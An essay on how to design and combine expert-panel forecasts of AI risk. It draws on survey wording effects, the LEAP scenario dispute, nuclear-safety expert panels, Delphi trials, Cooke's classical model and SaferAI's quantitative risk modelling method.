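The best-known wording effect in AI forecasting comes from surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The 2023 survey, by Grace and colleagues, produced the dates of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

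Both the order of the two dates and the 69-year gap between them are strange. An occupation consists of tasks. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Earlier waves had the same problem, with gaps of roughly 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest, because the answers are three years old and AI Impacts does not appear to have published a newer survey. When the journal article came out, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported the results as news, with only the earlier date in its headline. A panel that took its condition from that headline would not learn that the same survey gave 2116 for an almost identical event.

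*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first wave, says that question wording also affected the answers to all the forecasting questions. One version asked for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The other gave a period of 10, 25 or 50 years and asked for the probability. Both versions ask for points on the same curve, so someone who names 2045 as the 50% year should also give a 50% chance by 2045. The researchers averaged the two versions.

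Averaging is a sensible compromise when one survey includes both versions. In a matched design, however, one panel might give years and the next probabilities, so the organisers would have only one version of each step and nothing to average it with.

### Percentages and odds

A change of format can have an even larger effect on very small probabilities. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) report in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the Forecasting Research Institute recruited several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website for research participants. These participants first gave percentage estimates for the same extinction risks that the tournament's experts and superforecasters estimated. The researchers then returned to the same people, showed them the known probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, such as a lightning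 strike, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

| Median forecast for 2100 | Percentages | Odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered more. The examples clearly had some influence, because when the researchers removed the least likely ones in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger, the institute's research director, thought these people might be badly calibrated or might just have meant that the risk was very low.

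The format itself could also affect answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than the equivalent "1 in 20", so someone who wants to express mild worry may need to give a lower probability when answering in odds. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* similarly thought that 0.1% sounds low while "one in a thousand" sounds high. Another reader expected the examples to matter more than the format.

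As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. This is plausible, but a much smaller effect would still be very large. If odds and examples lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of 1,000, it would fall to about 1 in 33,000.

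The same problem can go unnoticed when people describe risks in words rather than numbers. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Two panels could agree in discussion that a risk is "low" and then give probabilities that differ a hundredfold.

Organisers can at least use the same format for every panel, which would make the answers more comparable but not necessarily more accurate. Morris notes that people often treat a tiny probability as zero until someone asks them to think about it, and then give it too much weight. Researchers can test formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. In 2024, Karger said that some formats had produced more accurate answers than others in early results from a few hundred people,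 but did not know whether later results would show the same.

Decomposition may reduce the problem of judging very small probabilities, because each step is more likely than the whole chain. Someone who answers 50%, 20% and 10% never has to decide whether the total risk is 1% or one in a million. The benefit disappears if any step is extremely unlikely, and many superforecasters thought the last steps of Carlsmith's chain were.

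### The LEAP scenario dispute

A forecast can also change meaning when it is reported. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert on LEAP saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The survey had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each at the end of 2030 as "best matching" the progress made. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that this question did not ask for the probabilities the institute announced.

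Panelists had to pick the "best matching" of the three scenarios, so a high number for "slow" does not mean they expected AI to have all the abilities in that scenario. If AI hardly improved at all, the slow scenario would still be the closest match, even though much of what it describes would not have happened. Similarly, "rapid" could be the best match even if the real world shared only some of that scenario's features.

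The second objection is that a share of votes is not a probability. Bouchard points out that forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of winning. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be so fast that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects 10% to choose it. This expert's average forecast is 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). Another expert is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that exactly 26% will choose "rapid". Both answer 26%, even though only the first thinks there is any chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

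This would cause errors when forecasts are chained. If the next panel gave a 30% chance of catastrophe after rapid progress, organisers who treated 26% as the probability of rapid progress would multiply the two and get 7.8%. If a majority vote is the test of rapid progress, the first expert's view implies 6% and the second's implies zero. The first expert could also have answered 10% instead of 26%, by giving the most likely share rather than the average.

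Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, accepted that the results should have included the words "best matching". Murphy defended presenting the results as probabilities, arguing that the future panel's judgement would stand in for a fact nobody can measure directly, and that researchers can reward people for predicting that judgement accurately. Murphy also said the question was one of many in LEAP and was written to be brief rather than to cover every possibility.

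Bouchard and a blogger called titotal kept raising the second objection. By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed the report to state that the average expert expected 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question correctly, but we can't tell from it how many people answered the question as written, and some may have given their own probability of rapid progress.

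The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids part of this difficulty. The answer is a true probability because a majority of panelists either will or will not agree that AGI exists. A later panel would still need to know that the first panel forecast a vote about AGI rather than AGI itself.

Bouchard originally complained about the slow scenario, which includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered the scenario as a whole "nearly AGI or AGI outright" and worried that calling it slow would push people's forecasts upwards. But Murphy reported that some panelists, who had read the same long description, thought the slow scenario had already arrived in 2025.

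### How could organisers keep the panels together?

No published experiment appears to have tested which remedies for a framing mismatch make AI risk forecasts more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who encountered the problem while studying something else.

The most obvious remedy is to define the event precisely enough that an outsider could decide whether it has happened. Organisers could test a draft definition by giving several people outside the panels a few imaginary outcomes and asking which count. If the testers disagree, the panels probably will too. Such a test might have helped LEAP, where Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about students' use of AI from their analysis because so many people had misunderstood it.

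Making a question more precise can also change it from what the organisers want to know. LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, for example, became partly a question about prize rules. If the second panel had assumed only that AI could solve such problems, it would have been wrong to multiply that panel's estimate by a low probability based on those rules. The organisers therefore need to give the second panel the full resolution criteria, not a summary.

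A shared written scenario can settle details that a definition leaves out, such as who has the system and what governments have done about it. In Karger and colleagues' economic survey, people who departed from the scenarios usually did so in the same direction, which is moderately encouraging. The argument over LEAP's slow scenario is less encouraging. A long scenario also has many features that may not occur together, so the first panel has to forecast either the exact combination, which is very unlikely to occur, or the nearest match, which is vague. A short scenario that fixes only the features most relevant to the next step would probably work better.

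Organisers can also ask several panels the linking question, whose outcome becomes the next panel's condition. In the earlier example, panel A would give "human-level AI" a 60% chance and panel B would give it 20%. That gap could reflect different definitions or different views about AI progress. The organisers could find out which by asking both panels about both the weak and the strong definition. If each panel answered 60% for the weak definition and 20% for the strong one, they would agree about AI progress and differ only in how they had used the term.

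Two groups may give similar answers to a question even if they understand it differently. In the adversarial collaboration, the two camps gave almost the same chance of powerful AI by 2100, but Karger suspected that they might have disagreed about how capable such systems would be. The organisers could not check this because they had used only one version of the question.

Someone who sits on two panels could notice a mismatch before anyone multiplies the answers. A biologist who had heard the security specialists talk about amateurs would know not to assume a well-funded laboratory. The evidence that this helps is mostly anecdotal. After the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, one participant doubted that comment threads suited such complex subjects and wished for calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. Another suggested teams of three to five people, with experts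 concentrating on questions they knew something about. But few people can contribute to two panels, and those who do may carry their mistakes from one to the other, which would make the panels' errors more correlated.

The easiest check is to ask every panel for the probability of the whole chain as well as its own step. In the example of human-level AI, a well-informed panel B would put the overall risk at about 3%, while multiplying the panels' step estimates would give 9%. The organisers would notice the difference and could then ask what panel B had assumed.

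Such a gap can have several causes. A framing mismatch, for example, is only one possible explanation for the gap between the superforecasters' direct estimate and the product of their answers to Carlsmith's steps. The overall probability is also the smallest number in the exercise, so it is the most sensitive to format. If one panel gives its total as a percentage and another gives odds after seeing a list of rare accidents, the totals could differ enormously even if both panels understood every step the same way.

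## What happened when nuclear safety and medicine used separate panels?

Nuclear engineers have the longest experience with matched designs. In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed NUREG-1150, an update of its 1975 Reactor Safety Study that covered severe accidents at five American nuclear power plants. The analysts followed each accident from the first fault, through damage to the reactor core and possible failure of the containment building, to the release of radioactive material and the harm to people nearby. They multiplied the frequency of each first fault by the conditional probabilities of the later stages, much as forecasters do for AI catastrophe.

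### Seven panels for one reactor accident

Many of these stages had never occurred at a real plant, so the NRC had to rely partly on expert opinion. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the NRC developed a formal process after reviewers criticised both the 1975 study and a first draft of the new one. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* lists the seven resulting panels, each with three to ten members.

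| Panel | One of its questions |
|---|---|
| Accident frequency | How often do the valves between the high- and low-pressure cooling systems fail? |
| Coolant pump seals | How often do the seals fail, and how badly do they leak? |
| Events inside the reactor vessel | How much hydrogen forms? |
| Containment loadings | How far does the pressure in the containment building rise when the vessel breaks? |
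| Molten core and containment | Does molten fuel melt through the steel shell around the reactor? |
| Containment structure | At what pressure does the building fail? |
| Source term | How much radioactive material escapes? |

The panels considered only questions that were very uncertain, mattered greatly to the total risk and had no widely accepted data. Project staff and specialists from national laboratories estimated the rest. The NRC chose panel members with recognised expertise, shown for example by publications in refereed journals, and mixed people from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. Specialists in decision analysis warned the panel members about overconfidence and gave them practice questions with known answers.

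The staff also tried to prevent framing mismatches by giving each panel a written definition of every issue, the conditions that other issues imposed on it, and an explanation of where it fitted into the whole analysis. A panel could add or drop issues, so the experts had some say over the steps as well as the numbers.

Each expert then gave probability distributions in a private interview, and the staff averaged them. To combine the panels' answers, a computer drew one value from each distribution, calculated the risk, and repeated this about 200 times. The result was a range of possible risks that reflected every panel's uncertainty. The method could also allow for correlations between quantities, which multiplying averages leaves out.

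### What the reviewers criticised

In *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, Taylor (1990) sent the NRC's commissioners the findings of a committee led by Herbert Kouts. The committee preferred the formal process to the usual one, in which analysts made informal judgements and did not always document them. But it doubted that another set of experts would reproduce the results. It also found that the panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience.

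The workload was sometimes excessive even though each panel had few issues. Many experts had to produce several thousand numbers, with detailed supporting documents, because the staff wanted full distributions for many conditions. Matching steps to specialists saves them from working on steps outside their field, but a single step can still take a lot of their time.

In some cases the committee thought that expert opinion had replaced work the analysts could have done. Experts had judged that cooling equipment would fail 70% to 80% of the time if temperatures exceeded its design limits, but nobody had calculated how hot the equipment would get. The committee would have preferred a calculation that experts then reviewed.

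One expert had a large effect on the earthquake estimates. Five seismic scientists, a group separate from the seven panels, had assigned weights to eight models of how shaking weakens with distance. Four gave one model no weight, but the fifth, who had created it, gave it all the weight, so it counted for 20% of the average. This was the main reason the resulting hazard estimates were consistently higher and more uncertain than those of a separate EPRI study.

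The difference was much larger in the means than in the medians. Using the median limits the effect of one expert's extreme answer, whether that expert is wrong or right. A matched design has no second panel whose answers might help organisers tell which is the case.

### The joint European and American study

NUREG-1150's schedule left no time to study uncertainty about the last stage, the effects of a release on people, beyond the variation caused by weather. Gregory and Harper explain that earlier estimates of this uncertainty had come mainly from the developers of the computer models. In 1991, the NRC and the European Commission began a joint study that asked specialists for these estimates instead.

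*Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) lists eight joint panels. A ninth panel, on countermeasures such as evacuation, was a European project.

| Panel | Experts | Questions | Example of what it estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric dispersion | 8 | 77 | Concentration of material at several distances downwind |
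| Deposition | 8 | 87 | Share of airborne iodine that rain removes |
| Deposited material and external doses | 10 | 505 | Radiation dose indoors compared with outdoors |
| Food chain, animals | 9 | 80 | Share of the caesium in feed that reaches meat |
| Food chain, soil and plants | 6 | 244 | Strontium in ripe grain |
| Internal doses | 9 | 332 | Share of swallowed plutonium that enters the blood |
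| Early health effects | 10 | 489 | Dose that kills half the people exposed |
| Late health effects | 10 | 106 | Cancer deaths within 40 years |

The panels had 70 seats, filled by 68 experts, two of whom served on two panels. For each question, experts gave a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles, so an expert who answered all 505 questions about deposited material gave 1,515 numbers.

The organisers asked experts only about quantities that somebody could measure, at least in principle. For example, one computer model calculated the width of a radioactive plume as A × distanceᴮ. Kraan (2002), in *Probabilistic Inversion in Uncertainty Analysis and related topics*, points out that A and B have no obvious physical meaning. The organisers therefore asked for the plume's width at several distances and worked backwards to find values of A and B that fitted the answers.

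This rule could also help with AI. Two panels are less likely to disagree about how many of 100 specified tasks a system completes than about what "strategic awareness" means.

The organisers took other precautions that the previous section recommended for AI panels. They tested draft questions on outside experts, then let panel members discuss and revise the questions at a first meeting. The members spent six to ten weeks on their estimates. Most panels then met again, and the experts explained their methods without revealing their numbers. This let them discover whether they had misunderstood a question, without drawing them towards their colleagues' estimates.

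### How equal weights widened the ranges

The joint study gave every expert on a panel equal weight. Goossens and Cooke say in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes* that a main reason was to include different approaches to modelling. But disagreement between experts then made the combined ranges very wide. If one expert is almost sure that a quantity is between 1 and 2, and another is almost sure that it is between 10 and 20, the combined range runs from about 1 to 20.

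Some of the combined ranges were still fairly narrow. The panel on early health effects put the whole-body dose that would kill half of exposed adults, if received at a high rate, at between 2.2 and 4.5 gray. But for the amount of settled material stirred up again onto crops, the top of the range was more than 10,000 times the bottom. Reporting only averages would have hidden both this difference and which steps most needed more research.

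### Asking experts about dependence

The organisers also needed to know which quantities tended to be high or low together. *Processing Expert Judgements in Accident Consequence Modelling* (Cooke and Kraan, 2000) gives an example about root crops contaminated with strontium and caesium. Experts imagined an experiment that found more strontium than their median estimate, then gave the probability that it would also find more caesium than their median estimate.

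An answer of 50% means that the strontium and caesium results are uncorrelated, 100% means that they rise and fall together, and 0% means that one is high when the other is low. The staff combined the experts' answers and converted them into a correlation for the computer model.

In the biological weapon example, a strong AI system made attacks both more likely and more deadly. If we learned that the chance of an attack was above its median, the system would have to be strong, so the correct answer to a similar question would be 100%. Security specialists and biologists who had never discussed the connection might each assume 50%.

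Ignoring correlations can make a result look too uncertain or too certain. Cooke and Kraan ran the root crop model with and without correlations between its inputs, and calculated the ratio of the result's 95th percentile to its 5th. For strontium deposited 90 days before harvest, the ratio was 223 with correlations and 1,696 without them. For strontium deposited 15 days before harvest, it was 3,000 with correlations and 1,503 without.

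The experts' answers about dependence may not be very accurate. Werner, Hanea and Morales note in *Expert Judgement in Health* that conditional probability questions were among the worst methods in an experiment from 2000. In the root crop example, one panel knew about both substances, but a question about the link between attacks and deaths would need people who understand both terrorism and epidemics, or a joint meeting of the two panels.

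### What RODOS lost by passing on averages

The component models of the European emergency system RODOS passed only averages to one another, partly because they produced such different kinds of output. Most gave a single prediction, a few used statistics, and others used fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth. Developers later built some models that estimated uncertainty, but Smith and colleagues describe this work as patchy. Even if every model had produced good estimates, nobody would have known which formula to use to combine them.

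In NUREG-1150, one panel estimated the pressure in the containment building after an accident, and another estimated the pressure at which the building would fail. Using only the average of each estimate could hide the risk of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure is equally likely to reach 4 or 8 bar, and the building is equally likely to fail at 7 or 9 bar. The averages are 6 and 8 bar, so a forecast based only on them would be that the building survives. But if the two pressures are independent, there is a 25% chance that the pressure reaches 8 bar in a building that fails at 7.

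The final output did not show decision makers this uncertainty either. One sample RODOS table estimates that moving 706,000 people would prevent 3,200 fatal cancers, while moving 160,000 and protecting the others by different means would prevent 1,700. Neither estimate has a range. A government might choose differently if the ranges overlapped heavily, especially since the first plan cost 28 billion roubles and the second 17 billion.

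A later project on British food poverty tried to avoid these problems. Barons, Fonseca and colleagues (2020) note in *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* that floods can disrupt both food production and distribution. If two panels make separate assumptions about floods, their forecasts may be inconsistent. The researchers recommend having one panel forecast floods and pass its whole probability distribution to the others. They also say that when one panel's output doesn't match the input another panel needs, someone may have to build an extra model to convert it.

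AI capability is a shared variable of the same kind. Organisers could ask one panel how capable systems are likely to become and give its full distribution to the panels on misuse and harm, so that those panels don't assume different systems. Any error by the first panel would then affect every later step, so the organisers should check how the result changes with a second panel's distribution. Barons and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept, not as evidence that such forecasts are more accurate.

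### Should panels see each other's answers?

Medical researchers have run experiments on what separate groups should see between rounds of a Delphi survey. Many of these surveys are used to choose a core outcome set, the minimum list of results that every trial of a treatment should report. Patients and health professionals usually rate the same items, so the surveys are closer to all-steps designs than to matched ones.

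*Three Nested Randomized Controlled Trials of Peer-Only or Multiple Stakeholder Group Feedback Within Delphi Surveys* (Brookes et al., 2016) compared two kinds of feedback in three such projects. Patients and professionals rated each item from 1 to 9. Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned people to see earlier ratings from only their own group or from both groups, shown separately.

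Among people who saw only their own group's ratings, patients and professionals made the same keep-or-drop decision on 65% to 82% of items, depending on the project. Among those who saw both groups' ratings, the figure was 74% to 94%. The kind of feedback did not affect how many ratings people changed or by how much, but 3% to 22% of items would have stayed on the final list under one kind of feedback and not the other.

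The effect may depend on how much the groups initially disagree. MacLennan and colleagues (2018) compared three kinds of feedback in another randomised trial and found no evidence of a difference between them, but their groups already agreed on most items. The two camps in the AI risk collaboration disagreed far more, and weeks of direct debate barely changed their forecasts.

Campbell and colleagues (1999) compared mixed panels with single-profession ones in *The Effect of Panel Membership and Feedback on Ratings in a Two-Round Delphi Survey*. British family doctors and health managers rated 240 possible measures of the quality of care, and the managers gave higher ratings overall. The researchers then randomly assigned people to see either everyone's ratings or only those of their own profession. Those who saw everyone's ratings moved towards the other profession's view.

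The choice of specialists also affects what medical panels conclude. Coulter and colleagues (1995) compared how an all-chiropractor panel and a mixed panel rated spinal manipulation for back pain. The chiropractors considered it appropriate in more cases. Like the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they may have known more about their field or had more faith in it.

None of these medical studies shows which panel was right, because they measured only ratings. Panelists can agree and still be wrong. Clinical trials could test some judgements about whether a treatment is appropriate, but there is no correct answer for how important an outcome is to patients.

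In a matched design, shared feedback would probably be most useful for definitions and reasons. The security specialists need to know what kind of attack the biologists have in mind, but not how probable the biologists think it is. The second meetings in the joint nuclear study separated definitions and reasons from probabilities in much the same way.

### Cooke's classical model

Researchers could check the accuracy of the nuclear studies only where measurements existed. Too few severe accidents have occurred to test most of NUREG-1150's answers. The dispersion panel's subject was easier to test, because researchers can release a harmless gas and measure where it goes. In one such test in Idaho in 1981, even the most sophisticated of three models could not reproduce the measured pattern.

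Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their answers to test questions from their own field. The organisers know the correct answers, but the experts do not. The model scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2007) reviews 45 panels that used the method.

For each test question, the expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in those intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the observed shares s₁ to s₄. The difference between them is

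I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

With N test questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2NI. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is unlikely to explain the expert's poor result.

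The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a very broad one covering the plausible answers. Someone who says "between 1 and 1,000" every time may be well calibrated but not very helpful. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and organisers usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.

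The next table shows three imaginary experts who each answered 20 test questions. The information scores are also invented, and there is no cut-off.

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 61% |
| Ben | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 39% |
| Carla | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2.0 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |

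Carla gives the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fall outside them when only a tenth should. Her narrow ranges can't make up for this, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Ben is somewhat less well calibrated than Ana but still gets substantial weight because his ranges are narrower than hers.

The method needs enough test questions to distinguish poor experts from unlucky ones. If Carla had answered only eight questions, with two true answers in each interval, her calibration score would have been 0.043 instead of 0.00014, and she would have received about 8% of the weight. Weighting can also leave very few experts with any influence. If the experts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a 61–39 split is only as accurate as an equally weighted average of about 1.9 experts, so part of the benefit of a panel is lost.

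### How large is the gain?

Scoring a weighted combination on the same questions used to set its weights would make it look more accurate than it is. Researchers instead set the weights with some test questions and measure accuracy on the others, a method called cross-validation.

*Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (Clemen, 2008) compared performance weights with equal weights by leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies. If neither method were better, performance weights would still win at least nine by chance about one time in five. Cooke replied that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights, because an expert who answered that question badly gains weight when it is removed and then has too much influence on the forecast for it.

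Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 newer studies. They used 80% of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the remaining 20% to score the results. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times.

Even so, the gain came from narrower ranges. On the new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the forecast will be used. An engineer choosing between designs may prefer a narrower range, while a government worried about a catastrophe may care more that the range includes the true value. Cooke's score multiplies calibration by informativeness, and a critic could reasonably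 combine them differently.

When the joint nuclear study also tried performance weights for dispersion and deposition, the ranges were narrower but not necessarily more accurate.

### Which test questions could AI panels use?

Test questions about the arrival of a capability are the easiest to find. Organisers could ask machine learning researchers to estimate how a trained but unreleased model scored on several benchmarks, or how long a task it could complete. The organisers would need many different kinds of test, because one unexpectedly capable model can make every forecast too low at once, as happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

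Misalignment researchers could estimate how often an unreleased model broke its instructions in a set of safety tests. Security specialists could estimate how many novices completed a laboratory task with a model's help in a trial whose results were still secret. They could also estimate how many attacks of a certain kind the authorities recorded last year. Biologists could estimate the size of past outbreaks that few people remember. Economists could estimate how many firms in an industry had adopted a tool by a given date.

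The answers to such questions may be uncertain, since an AI model's score can depend on the instructions and tools that testers give it. Experiments on the same quantity can give different results, so Kraan developed a version of the calibration score that allows for measurement error.

The greatest difficulty is finding test questions that are relevant to the forecast. Someone who knows how large past outbreaks were may still misjudge an epidemic that an attacker designed with AI. In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to forecasts of risk by 2100, so weighting experts by their accuracy on similar questions might hardly change the long-run estimate. There are no test questions for the final step of a chain that ends in human extinction.

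Test questions could still help organisers choose between panels. In most classical model studies, only the specialists answer them, so the scores show which specialist to trust but not whether organisers chose the right profession. If biologists and superforecasters answered the same 30 questions about outbreaks, organisers could compare their scores before assigning the step to either group.

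## How have AI risk studies divided the work among experts?

Researchers who model AI risk have borrowed many methods from nuclear safety, including event trees, structured expert interviews and computer simulation, but not its separate expert panels. In the most detailed models, one group of specialists estimates every step. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, but the study divided AI risk by type of harm rather than into steps in a chain.

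### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published its method in December 2025. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, its researchers describe six stages:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a kind of attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who do not use AI, mostly from past incidents.
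4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how capable an AI system is.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if the attackers had a system of a given capability.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The expected yearly damage from misuse is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. In a hypothetical case, if ten groups each made five attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected damage would be $1 million a year. If AI raised each factor by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

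*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one of them, a ransomware attack. They looked at tasks from a benchmark and, for each one, imagined an AI system that could reliably solve it but nothing harder, then estimated what attackers could do with that system. The scenario had ten quantities to estimate, each at about five levels of AI capability, so an expert made as many as 50 estimates in a round. Under SaferAI's version of the IDEA protocol, experts also give a lowest and a highest plausible value with each estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between them, for a total of up to 200 numbers.

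In this method, superforecasters have the unusual role of probing the specialists' reasons during the discussion between the two rounds, while giving no answers of their own. The specialists also get practice in calibration and advice on forecasting. This could combine the strengths of the two groups, although SaferAI has not compared panels with and without such questioners.

SaferAI's researchers have the same specialists estimate every quantity in a scenario because they think working on one quantity helps people estimate the others. This is the opposite of a matched design and closest to an all-steps design with only one panel, so it cannot show whether experts from another profession would have answered differently. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

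### Why the simulation uses one expert at a time

In each of many runs, the simulation picks one expert at random, draws every value at random from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. The experts have equal weight, unlike in Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who did better on test questions.

Suppose that a chain has two steps and the panel has two experts. The numbers are invented.

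| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Unworried expert | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 25% | 30% | 10.5% |

If each run uses one expert's answers, the result is the average of the two products, 10.5%. Averaging the answers for each step before multiplying gives 7.5% (25% × 30%). With a matched design, only one expert would answer each step, so the result would be 4% or 5%, depending on which expert answered which step.

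None of these figures is necessarily right. But SaferAI's approach captures that the person who expects step 1 also expects step 2, which a matched design cannot do because no expert estimates both steps. It also shows the disagreement, since the simulated results cluster around 20% and 1%.

The nine experts, all from cybersecurity, disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Their disagreement also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. How many people would attempt a crime depends on money and the risk of arrest as well as technical difficulty, so criminologists or economists might have had something to add. If the organisers could have afforded a second panel for just a few questions, the ones about quantities would have been good choices.

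Murray and colleagues describe their numerical results as tentative and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

### How finely should a scenario be split?

SaferAI's researchers think that splitting a scenario into many small parts makes each part easier to think about and easier to link to a benchmark that tests a narrow skill. The model also shows which part is holding attackers back, so defenders know where to spend their money.

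But a detailed model can be less accurate. An expert asked whether a skilled group could break into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such groups succeed by any route. A model that lists particular routes will leave some out. SaferAI's researchers do not claim to have listed every route, but for simplicity they set the probability of success by an unlisted route to zero. This makes the total too low, as the omitted routes did in the biological weapon example.

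The researchers also warn that experts who estimate narrow parts may each imagine a different mechanism, so the combined estimates may not describe any coherent scenario. This framing mismatch can arise even within a single panel, although someone might notice during discussion that a colleague has a different attack in mind. Specialists on separate panels would have to discover the mismatch from written definitions.

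Their main rule is to keep splitting a step until an expert can estimate each part, but to stop if choosing the parts would add more error than having the expert consider every route at once. This is usually the case when there are records of how often a step succeeds but not of how it succeeds. The rule would be harder to follow in a matched design, where organisers might need to split a step because two professions each know half of it, even if the only good data describe the step as a whole.

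### A reviewer and three false estimates

SaferAI's researchers themselves estimated what the risk would be without AI, and an outside specialist then reviewed each scenario. To test the review, the researchers altered three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the reasons to match. They warned the reviewer that some values might be false, but didn't say which ones or how many.

| Part of the attack | Original estimate | Altered estimate | Reviewer's response |
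|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' software | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high", perhaps 60% |
| Gaining wider access | 70% | 90% | "A little high, too" |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be "a significant blocker" |

The reviewer objected to all three and leaned towards the original number each time. The researchers concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk.

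One reviewer's responses to three altered estimates are thin evidence for that conclusion. Unlike most reviewers, this one had been told to look for errors. Two of the objections were mild enough for a busy research team to ignore. The published log covers only the altered estimates, so readers can't tell how many unaltered ones the reviewer also thought were too high. Leaning towards the original estimate shows only that the reviewer agreed with the researchers, since nobody knows the true probabilities.

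Mild objections can matter when the estimates are multiplied. The three original estimates multiply to 31.5%, and the altered ones multiply to 19%, because one false number was too low and the other two were too high. If the researchers had acted only on the clearest objection and restored the 90%, the product would have risen to 69%, which is further from the original than 19% is.

### 272 experts who chose their own subjects

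The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026, came closer to matching people with subjects they knew. The researchers divided AI risk into 24 domains, such as fraud, loss of privacy and environmental harm. Experts rated the severity of only the domains they said they had relevant knowledge of. The number of experts per domain ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems.

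The experts specialised only loosely. The expert counts for all the domains add up to 2,296, so the average expert claimed knowledge of more than eight of the 24. To take part, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. They did not have to prove their knowledge of a particular domain, so someone could rate AI-enabled weapons without having studied weapons.

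The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all three. For each domain, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

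Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic safeguards, both fell to about 12%. Power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm also stayed above 10%, and all 24 risks stayed above 5%. The researchers described these safeguards only briefly and admit that experts may have imagined different policies, so the size of the reduction is hard to interpret.

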